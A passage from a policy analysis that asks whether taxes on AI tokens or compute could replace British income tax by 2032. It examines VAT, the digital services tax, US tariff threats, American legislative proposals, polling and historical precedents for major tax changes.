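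Resale through another country is harder to stop. The consultancy could set up an affiliate in Dubai that buys the tokens and charges the London office a management fee. Tax authorities can look through payments between related companies. They can do much less if a London client buys a finished report from an unrelated Dubai consultancy that used AI to write it, because the tokens were billed in Dubai and only the report reaches Britain.

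If a company runs an open-weight model on its own machines, no cloud company keeps a record of the computing. Irwin and colleagues suggest registering advanced chips internationally and building tracking into them. A British inspector could visit a server room in London without either measure, but would need foreign help to inspect one in Dubai. The countries with the most to gain from hosting untaxed machines would have the least reason to join the register.

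In the abstract for an INET Oxford seminar in October 2026, *Token taxes as a mechanism for reducing AI-driven power concentration*, Irwin acknowledges that many technical, economic and legal questions about the proposal remain unanswered. He is now trying to model how such a tax would affect the British economy.

### VAT already reaches foreign AI

Governments have already solved part of this problem with VAT. A foreign company that sells AI subscriptions to British consumers must register with HMRC and charge 20 per cent VAT, even if it has no office or data centre in Britain.

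Business customers account for the tax themselves under a rule called the reverse charge. The consultancy enters £20,000 of VAT on its return, as if it were the seller, and claims the £20,000 back on the same return. VAT therefore raises nothing from most workplace AI outside banks, insurers and other organisations that can't reclaim all their VAT.

Parliament could change this by refusing the refund for AI services, as it already does for client entertainment and most company cars. The consultancy would then owe £20,000, and HMRC could collect it without auditing anyone in California or Norway, because the consultancy is in London, where HMRC can inspect its books. This is the easiest way for Britain to tax foreign AI that replaces British workers. If British customers spend £11 billion a year on AI, the change would raise at most £2.2 billion a year.

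It has the drawbacks of any tax on business purchases, and HMRC would still need to decide how much of an office software subscription pays for AI. A business could still avoid it by buying the finished report from Dubai, since the VAT on consultancy would remain refundable. But it shows that, with imported AI, Britain would have more trouble keeping the taxpayer's business in the country than finding the taxpayer.

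### The digital services tax

Britain also taxes the sales of large, mostly foreign technology companies. Since April 2020 its digital services tax has charged 2 per cent of the revenue that search engines, social media platforms and online marketplaces earn from British users. It applies only to groups that earn more than £500 million worldwide from these services, including more than £25 million from British users. *Under threat* (2025), a briefing by the British research group TaxWatch, counts around 30 other countries with similar taxes.

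| Financial year | Revenue from the digital services tax |
|---|---|
| 2021–22 | £380 million |
| 2022–23 | £576 million |
| 2023–24 | £678 million |
| 2024–25 | £808 million |
| 2025–26 | £944 million |

The latest figure comes from Bloomberg Tax's *Tech Companies Pay £944 Million in UK Digital Services Taxes* (2026), and the earlier ones come from the government's review. The OBR expected the tax to raise £1.4 billion in 2030–31, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Digital Services Tax Revenue in UK to Hit £1.4 Billion by 2031* (2025).

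The tax has been easy to run. It cost HMRC £6.3 million to set up, and by late 2025 HMRC had found no avoidance or fraud. Companies use information they already have to work out where their users are, and may make reasonable adjustments. Because the tax falls on revenue, a company can't reduce it by inflating its costs. This is encouraging for a tax on AI sales, but a 2 per cent charge gives companies little reason to avoid it. A yield of £944 million implies taxable revenue of about £47 billion. To replace income tax, the rate on that revenue would have to be about 700 per cent, which would give companies a much stronger reason to avoid it.

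Campaigners want the government to extend the digital services tax to AI companies. A 2 per cent tax on £11 billion would raise about £220 million, less than a thousandth of income tax revenue. It could raise even less, because the existing tax has an alternative calculation that can lower the bill for services with an operating margin below 2.5 per cent. If Parliament kept that rule, an AI company that was still losing money might owe little or nothing.

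The main threat to the tax has come from the American government, which regards such taxes as discrimination against American companies. In April 2026 President Donald Trump threatened Britain with "a big tariff" (Lacey, 2026, *The UK tax that makes President Trump furious*). On 26 June he promised an immediate tariff of 100 per cent on the exports of any country that taxed American digital services (CBS News, *Trump vows immediate 100% tariff if countries levy digital services tax*). The tariff would override existing trade agreements, according to a Chinese news report (龙, *签了协议也没用？*). White House officials planned to use a 1974 law that allows retaliation against discriminatory taxes. Canada had already abandoned its tax in June 2025 to improve trade relations.

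British business groups warned that a dispute could cost manufacturers billions (Koopman 2026, *UK firms ‘bracing for change’ as Trump revives tariff threat*). In August, after the Trump administration insisted that the threat was "not a bluff", the British government indicated that it might reconsider the tax (Ventura 2026, *U.K. Signals Willingness to Reconsider Digital Services Tax After Trump Tariff Threat*). The tax was still in force in late September, when the campaign group Tax Justice UK and more than twenty other organisations published an open letter, *Don’t cave in to Trump on digital services tax* (2026). The letter notes that Italy and Malaysia have widened or raised their taxes despite American pressure.

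Britain sells roughly £60 billion of goods a year to the United States, more than sixty times what the tax raises, so even a small chance of a 100 per cent tariff is a strong reason to give way. If taxes on AI raised hundreds of billions, Britain could not give them up to protect £60 billion of exports. But the American government could then make a more powerful threat than tariffs, which is to cut off access to American AI models. It already restricts China's access to advanced chips, and a country whose offices ran on American models could hardly risk losing them.

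### Acting alone or together

Ansell's main worry about a British token tax, in a passage from his IPPR paper that The National quotes, is that British firms in high-value services would pay a tax on AI that their rivals abroad would not. He also doubts that Britain could persuade American and Chinese companies to accept continuous audits for the benefit of the British Treasury.

The harm to British firms would depend on the tax rate. A London firm that had replaced £10 million of wages with £1 million of AI would pay £100,000 a year under a 10 per cent tax, which few clients would notice. But if AI costs a tenth of the wages it replaces, Britain would need a rate of 277 per cent to replace income tax. The firm would then pay £2.77 million a year, while a New York competitor using the same software would pay none. Clients could move their business to New York, and the Treasury would lose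 both the token tax and the firm's corporation tax.

VAT avoids this problem because Britain refunds it on exports and charges it on imports. A token tax could do the same only if customs officials could tell how much AI was used to produce an imported legal opinion, which the opinion itself doesn't show. The European Union tries to do something similar for the carbon emitted in making imported steel and cement, but inspectors can check a steelworks' chimneys and fuel bills.

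An agreement among states would therefore have to set a common definition of the tax and a minimum rate. It would also have to assign collection to the customer's country and give that country's officials the right to see records that cloud companies hold abroad. Countries would have to decide how to treat a multinational that buys AI in one country for staff in twenty countries. They could avoid taxing the same sale twice by adapting a rule in Britain's digital services tax, which halves the charge on a marketplace sale when the other party is in a country with a similar tax.

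The closest attempt so far is Pillar One, a plan to let countries tax part of the profits of the largest multinationals according to where their users are. More than 130 countries agreed on an outline in October 2021 but have not finished the plan. Britain has moved its target date from 2024 to 2027, according to Bloomberg Tax's *UK Studies Global Deal on Digital Taxes by 2027 Amid OECD Delays* (2025), and Tax Justice UK blames the American government for derailing the talks. Even if completed, Pillar One would apply only to profits, so it would bring Britain nothing from an unprofitable AI company.

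Irwin and colleagues would therefore start with a smaller "coalition of the willing". They point out that the European Union enacted its data protection law and the AI Act despite American opposition, and that AI companies would not want to lose such a large market. But an EU-wide digital tax would need the consent of all 27 member states, which seems very unlikely. A coalition could go ahead without those that refused, but its firms would compete with firms in New York and Dubai that paid no such tax. So the coalition could charge a few per cent fairly safely, but not the rates needed to replace income tax.

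## Whether governments could make the change in six years

A legislature would have to enact even a tax of a few per cent, and for Blomfield to be right, it would also have to give up income tax. In early December 2026, about five years and four months of his six-year period remained.

### What American politicians have proposed

On 6 August, Representative Greg Casar introduced the bill closest to Blomfield's idea, the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026). The tax revenue would pay for a new Work Protection Administration, modelled on the agency that employed millions of Americans during the Depression. According to the Office of Rep. Greg Casar, the new agency would give grants to states, cities, tribes, nonprofits and unions to build housing, modernise infrastructure and widen access to child and elder care.

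The tax would pay for few jobs at its starting rates. A 3 per cent tax on $300 billion of AI sales would raise $9 billion, enough to employ 150,000 people for a year at $60,000 a job. That is about one job for every thousand in the country. Casar would raise the rates as unemployment rises, but each additional percentage point of unemployment is about 1.7 million people. Employing them all would cost about $100 billion, a third of present AI sales. The bill therefore relies on AI sales growing enormously while jobs disappear. Serena Booth, a computer scientist at Brown University who supports the bill, accepts that the tax will raise little if Silicon Valley's predictions of job losses are wrong.

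Senator Ron Wyden's proposal came out on the same day. Besides taxing data centres' receipts, it would end three tax breaks for new data centres, including the immediate deduction of equipment costs. It would also tax services that data centres in space sell to American customers, but the Senate Finance Committee's Democratic staff have not decided what to do about ordinary foreign data centres. They invited comments until 31 August and planned to publish draft legislation in the autumn.

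Senator Elizabeth Warren proposed a tax on data centres' energy use in May, along with a wealth tax and a minimum tax on companies, according to Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026). She would spend the money on health care, and Common Dreams quotes her on free education, a jobs guarantee and better unemployment insurance.

The table lists these alongside four other proposals. *AI Tax Coming?* (Kumaresan, 2026) describes Senator Brian Schatz's plans, and Leddy details Representative Andrea Salinas's bill.

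| Sponsor | Tax | Use of the money | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casar | 2% of the value of tokens or 3% of AI revenue, whichever raises more; rates rise if unemployment passes 5% | Public job creation | House bill, August 2026 |
| Wyden | "Low single-digit" percentage of data centres' receipts | Open to comment; Wyden favours help for people harmed by AI | White paper, August 2026 |
| Warren | Tax on data centres' energy use | Health care, education, jobs | Article in *Time* magazine, May 2026 |
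| Salinas | 1 cent per kilowatt-hour used by data centres above 1 megawatt | Public lands, housing, waste sites, infrastructure | House bill, August 2026 |
| Schatz | Tax on AI companies' revenue, at rising rates | Hiring of displaced workers by states and local governments | Plans reported in March 2026 |
| Sanders | One-time 50% tax, paid in shares | Payments to Americans, or as Congress decides | Senate bill, June 2026 |
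| Warner | End of immediate deduction for AI data centres | None specified | Senate bill, July 2026 |

Salinas expects to raise $1.76 billion a year, which is exactly 1 cent on each of the 176 billion kilowatt-hours that American data centres used in 2023. A tax on the same electricity would need a rate about 1,500 times hers to replace the individual income tax.

All seven proposals would add to existing taxes. Their sponsors talk about new spending or fairer treatment of AI companies, and none of them offers voters a lower income tax in return. Wyden's staff say their measures should come on top of a higher corporate income tax. President Trump, the best-known American politician who talks about ending income tax, has suggested paying for it with tariffs. For Blomfield's prediction to come true, a majority would have to support both taxing AI and ending income tax, and at present those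 policies have support from different parties.

### Congress after the midterm elections

The Democrats' victory in November only slightly improves the prospects for taxing AI before 2029. Bills that the present Congress has not passed will lapse when it ends on 3 January 2027, so Casar and the others will have to reintroduce theirs. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, points out that anything the new Congress passes must survive a veto from a president who wants only light regulation of AI. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thinks the elections could bring a federal standard for AI, tougher oversight and closer ties to Europe, none of which is a tax.

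Some Republicans might vote for a tax on AI companies. Senator Josh Hawley told Roll Call that the push for one was "not bad". Senator Mike Rounds, who co-chairs the Senate's AI caucus, gave the more usual Republican view, that taxing AI would slow its development in America and send it elsewhere. Congress has also been slow to pass AI laws of any kind. In late September, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported that the only AI measure with a plausible chance of passing before the elections was a "relatively toothless" one about electricity costs.

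Trump's term ends in January 2029. The 2017 tax law became law eleven months after that year's inauguration. If the next president wanted a compute tax and Congress moved as fast, the tax could become law by the end of 2029, a little over two years before Blomfield's later deadline.

States can act sooner, but their taxes are smaller and data centres can easily choose another state. Maryland has charged a 3 per cent sales tax on data and information-technology services since July 2025. A 2025 Minnesota law charges the state's largest data centres a yearly fee and taxes their electricity, but it also lengthened their exemption from sales tax on equipment. In Michigan, state senator Mallory McMorrow has called for a token tax on commercial uses of AI to pay for apprenticeships.

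### Present tax breaks

For now, governments mostly use the tax system to encourage the building of data centres. Ramzanali cites a count by the Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy, a left-leaning research group, of the federal tax breaks that five large technology companies received in 2025:

| Company | Federal tax breaks, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Microsoft | $18.7 billion |
| Alphabet | $18.4 billion |
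| Amazon | $17.4 billion |
| Meta | $13.7 billion |
| Nvidia | $6.8 billion |
| Total | $75.0 billion |

That is about eight times what a 3 per cent tax on AI sales would raise. But the total covers everything these companies do, including online shopping and advertising, so it is not a subsidy for AI alone. Part of it is also tax that is only delayed, because companies that deduct equipment at once have less to deduct later. While investment keeps growing, though, each year's new deductions exceed the old ones that have run out, so the delay continues.

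OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI pay no federal corporate income tax because they make no profit, according to Ramzanali. They would therefore have to pay a tax on their sales, but a higher corporate tax rate would not affect them until they made a profit.

The main state tax break is the exemption from sales tax. The AI Now Institute's *Repeal Tax Subsidies Given to AI Firms and Data Center Speculators* calls on federal legislators to stop data centres from receiving it, along with reductions in the local property taxes that pay for schools. The institute campaigns against the industry, but Scott Lincicome of the libertarian Cato Institute also wants the subsidies to end, and Leddy quotes his prediction that companies will build the data centres without them. Ending tax breaks is the one AI tax measure with support from both ends of American politics, but it would not introduce a compute tax.

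### Britain

The British government has shown no sign of wanting to replace income tax. In the Budget of 28 October 2026, HM Treasury ruled out broad-based tax rises. The Chancellor said in his *Budget 2026 speech* that he had kept the promise not to raise tax on working people (Healey, 2026). This promise protects workers from a higher income tax, but it is not a plan to abolish the tax.

Tax Justice UK estimates that all the Budget's revenue-raising measures will bring in £6.5 billion a year by 2030–31, less than 2 per cent of what income tax raises. By the same group's account, the two much larger Budgets of the previous Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, added £66 billion a year. To replace income tax, a government would need to raise about five times that from AI alone. Healey's forecasts run to 2031–32, the last tax year in Blomfield's period, and show borrowing falling to 1.8 per cent of GDP,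 which would be very unlikely if income tax were about to disappear.

Ministers have at least considered the risk to revenue. When asked in August 2025 what assessment the Chancellor had made of AI's effect on the tax base, Reynolds (2025, in *Taxation*) replied for the Treasury that it does a wide range of analysis and works with the science department on how AI may change the economy. MPs have since raised the matter more urgently. In a Commons debate in July 2026, one argued that taxing work more heavily than capital gives firms a reason to automate, and that this could erode the revenue that funds public services, according to Westminster Brief.

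The UK government is paying to attract data centres. It has committed £2 billion to AI infrastructure over the rest of the decade, according to PublicTechnology (2025), and Koopman reports that the October Budget added more than £700 million for AI safety and British technology firms. In designated AI Growth Zones, the government promises to save a 500-megawatt data centre up to £80 million a year on electricity and to connect it up to five years sooner. If the data centre ran at full power all year, it would save about 1.8 pence per kilowatt-hour. A tax that replaced income tax would cost it at least £13 per kilowatt-hour in 2030, so ministers would first have to abandon their policy of subsidising data centres, which they are now expanding.

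A small AI tax is easier to imagine than one that replaces income tax. In *An AI tax in the UK*, the accountancy firm CHC expects proposals to appear in manifestos and Budget submissions within one to two years. It expects any tax that follows to start narrow and broaden later. The European Parliament considered a robot tax in 2017 and rejected it.

### What AI companies and investors want

OpenAI wants governments to rely more on taxing capital. In April 2026, its *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* suggested higher taxes on company profits, on the largest capital gains and perhaps on "sustained AI-driven returns" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). It gave much less prominence to "taxes related to automated labor", which might include a compute tax. The paper calls its ideas "intentionally early and exploratory" (OpenAI, 2026), so they don't commit OpenAI to supporting any particular bill.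 OpenAI makes no profit at present, so higher taxes on profits would cost it nothing for some time, while a token tax would cost it money at once.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has also become less worried about the problem the paper was meant to address. Roll Call reports that in late May he said the "jobs apocalypse" he had feared looked less likely.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei has been more specific about taxing AI itself, suggesting a tax of 3 per cent of revenue from model use. In a January 2026 essay that Roll Call quotes, he argued that extreme inequality would justify "a more robust tax policy on basic moral grounds". He also warned billionaires that if they did not back a good version of such a policy, they would get "a bad version designed by a mob". In the podcast episode *The Case for an AI Token Tax*, NLW (2026) counts the investor Mark Cuban among those who have proposed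 taxing tokens. Neither man is known for wanting to abolish income tax.

The investor Vinod Khosla comes closer to that half of Blomfield's prediction. He would exempt everybody who earns less than $100,000 from federal income tax and make up the money by taxing capital gains more, according to another article in Fortune (2026). Americans below roughly that income pay only about an eighth of the individual income tax, or some $340 billion a year, so most people could stop paying it while the government kept most of the revenue. If that happened by 2032, many voters would think Blomfield had been right, even though income tax would still exist and the change would not have come from taxing compute.

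### Public opinion

Polls in both countries find more support than opposition for taxing AI.

| Poll | People asked | What they were asked about | In favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, May 2026 | Britons | "A tax on work done by AI" | 47%, with 20% against |
| Opinium for King's College London, April 2026 | 2,000 UK residents aged 16 or over | A tax on companies to pay for retraining | 53% |
| Project 270, October 2026 | Registered voters in presidential battleground states | New taxes on AI and big technology companies | 64% |
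| Working Families Power, June 2026 | Working-class American voters | Taxing "large corporations that replace workers with AI" to support workers | 69% |
| Data for Progress, July 2026 | American voters | A tax on AI companies to pay for job training | 74% |

YouGov asked its question after the BBC reported a technology entrepreneur's call for such a tax. Between 55 and 58 per cent of Labour, Liberal Democrat and Green voters were in favour. Conservative voters supported it by 38 to 27 per cent, while Reform UK voters split almost evenly, 34 to 31. A third of Britons took neither side, so opinion could change once a government publishes a rate and people learn who would pay.

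Support is higher when the question names a good cause. In the Opinium survey published by King's College London, the retraining tax and government-guaranteed retraining each had 53 per cent support. Data for Progress found that 74 per cent of American voters would tax AI companies to pay for job training, but only 59 per cent would do so for a universal basic income. A tax that replaced income tax would pay for the hospitals and pensions people already have, which may win less support than a new programme.

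The American polls come from groups with political aims. Data for Progress and Working Families Power are progressive organisations. Project 270's pollsters include Impact Research, which works mainly for Democrats, and their question combined AI with big technology companies, which were unpopular before ChatGPT existed. Ramzanali, who cites the Project 270 and Working Families figures, favours action too. But the British polls also show support, so it is probably real. The polls measure willingness to tax large companies, and the pollsters did not ask people whether they would pay three or four times as much for AI, which is closer to what replacing income tax would involve.

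### How long large tax changes take

Legislatures have often introduced major taxes in less than five years.

| Tax | Announcement | Start | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| British VAT | March 1971 | April 1973 | 2 years |
| Australian goods and services tax | August 1998 | July 2000 | 2 years |
| Indian goods and services tax | February 2006 | July 2017 | 11 years |
| British digital services tax | October 2018 | April 2020 | 1½ years |
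| British levy on oil and gas companies' extra profits | May 2022 | The same day | none |

India took much longer because the states had to agree to give up some of their taxes, and any compute tax that needs a treaty could face a similar delay. Britain could start its oil and gas levy on the day it was announced because it already taxed the same companies' profits under special rules, so officials knew who owed the money and how to calculate it. For a token tax, they would have to work out both.

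If a British government elected in 2029 announced a compute tax in March 2030 and introduced it as quickly as VAT was introduced, it could begin collecting in April 2032, right at Blomfield's deadline. A government that started in 2027 would have three years to spare. There is therefore enough time to introduce a compute tax by 2032, but new taxes usually start small. VAT began at 10 per cent and took 38 years to reach 20. The digital services tax first raised money in 2021 and still raises less than £1 billion a year.

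Exchanging one large tax for another has been slower still. The best British example is the Budget of June 1979, when the government raised VAT from 8 per cent on most goods to 15 per cent and cut the basic rate of income tax from 33 to 30 per cent. The higher VAT took effect within a week. But although this was one of the boldest tax changes in modern British history and used two taxes that were already in place, it cut the basic rate by only three points. Blomfield's exchange would have to abolish today's 20 per cent basic rate and the higher rates as well.

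Some governments have abolished income tax. Britain's Parliament did so in 1802 and 1816, when wars with France ended and military spending fell. The tax returned within a year the first time and in 1842 the second. Antigua and Barbuda, a Caribbean country of about 100,000 people, abolished its personal income tax in the 1970s, restored it in 2005 and abolished it again in 2016. Mississippi passed a law in 2025 to phase out its income tax, but the rate will still be 3 per cent in 2030, and further cuts depend on state revenue.

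Alaska is the closest precedent for what Blomfield expects, because new revenue from oil allowed it to stop taxing wages. Companies discovered oil at Prudhoe Bay in 1968, the pipeline opened in 1977, and the legislature repealed the income tax in 1980. The repeal came three years after the first large revenue, well within Blomfield's six years. But Alaska had only about 400,000 people, the state owned the land above the oil, and production could not move to another country. Legislators also had the new money coming in before they gave up the old tax. Since oil prices fell, Alaskan politicians have debated restoring the income tax several times.

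### What an emergency could speed up

A sudden collapse in employment would change what legislators were willing to do. Axios' *OpenAI proposes new AI doom scenario* (2026) observes that American policymaking, though rigid, can move surprisingly fast when economic events become extreme. In March 2020 Congress passed a $2.2 trillion relief law two weeks after the president declared a national emergency. But Congress borrowed the money and did not seek a new tax to pay for the law. Governments in a crisis tend to borrow before they raise taxes, as long as lenders are willing.

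Legislators can also pass rules for an emergency before it happens. Under Casar's bill, rates would rise with unemployment without another vote. Schatz's second proposal, as Kumaresan describes it, would start an automatic response across the federal government once unemployment had exceeded 5.5 per cent for two quarters in a row. Such rules avoid the wait for a vote once a crisis begins, but Congress has to pass them beforehand, and the veto makes that difficult until 2029.

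The most encouraging precedent for Blomfield is the Second World War. Receipts from the American individual income tax rose from $0.9 billion in 1940 to $19.7 billion in 1944. They more than doubled each year on average, which is close to the pace that British spending on AI would have to sustain for six years. Congress achieved this by taxing tens of millions of people who had previously earned too little to owe anything, and by making employers withhold the tax from pay. Those wages already existed and were rising because of the war, whereas spending on AI computing would have to grow before a tax on it could replace income tax.

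Wartime governments also kept their old taxes while they added new ones, and a government facing mass unemployment would have the same reason to do so. It would need money for benefits, and the people still earning would be best able to pay. The unemployed would have little reason to demand an end to income tax, since they would have no income to tax.

National Insurance is more likely to be cut, because it raises the cost of employing people relative to using machines. A government desperate to save jobs could cut it quickly. In November 2023 the British government announced a two-point cut in employees' National Insurance, which took effect six weeks later. Abolishing the tax would cost about £202 billion a year at today's wages, and less as wages fell.
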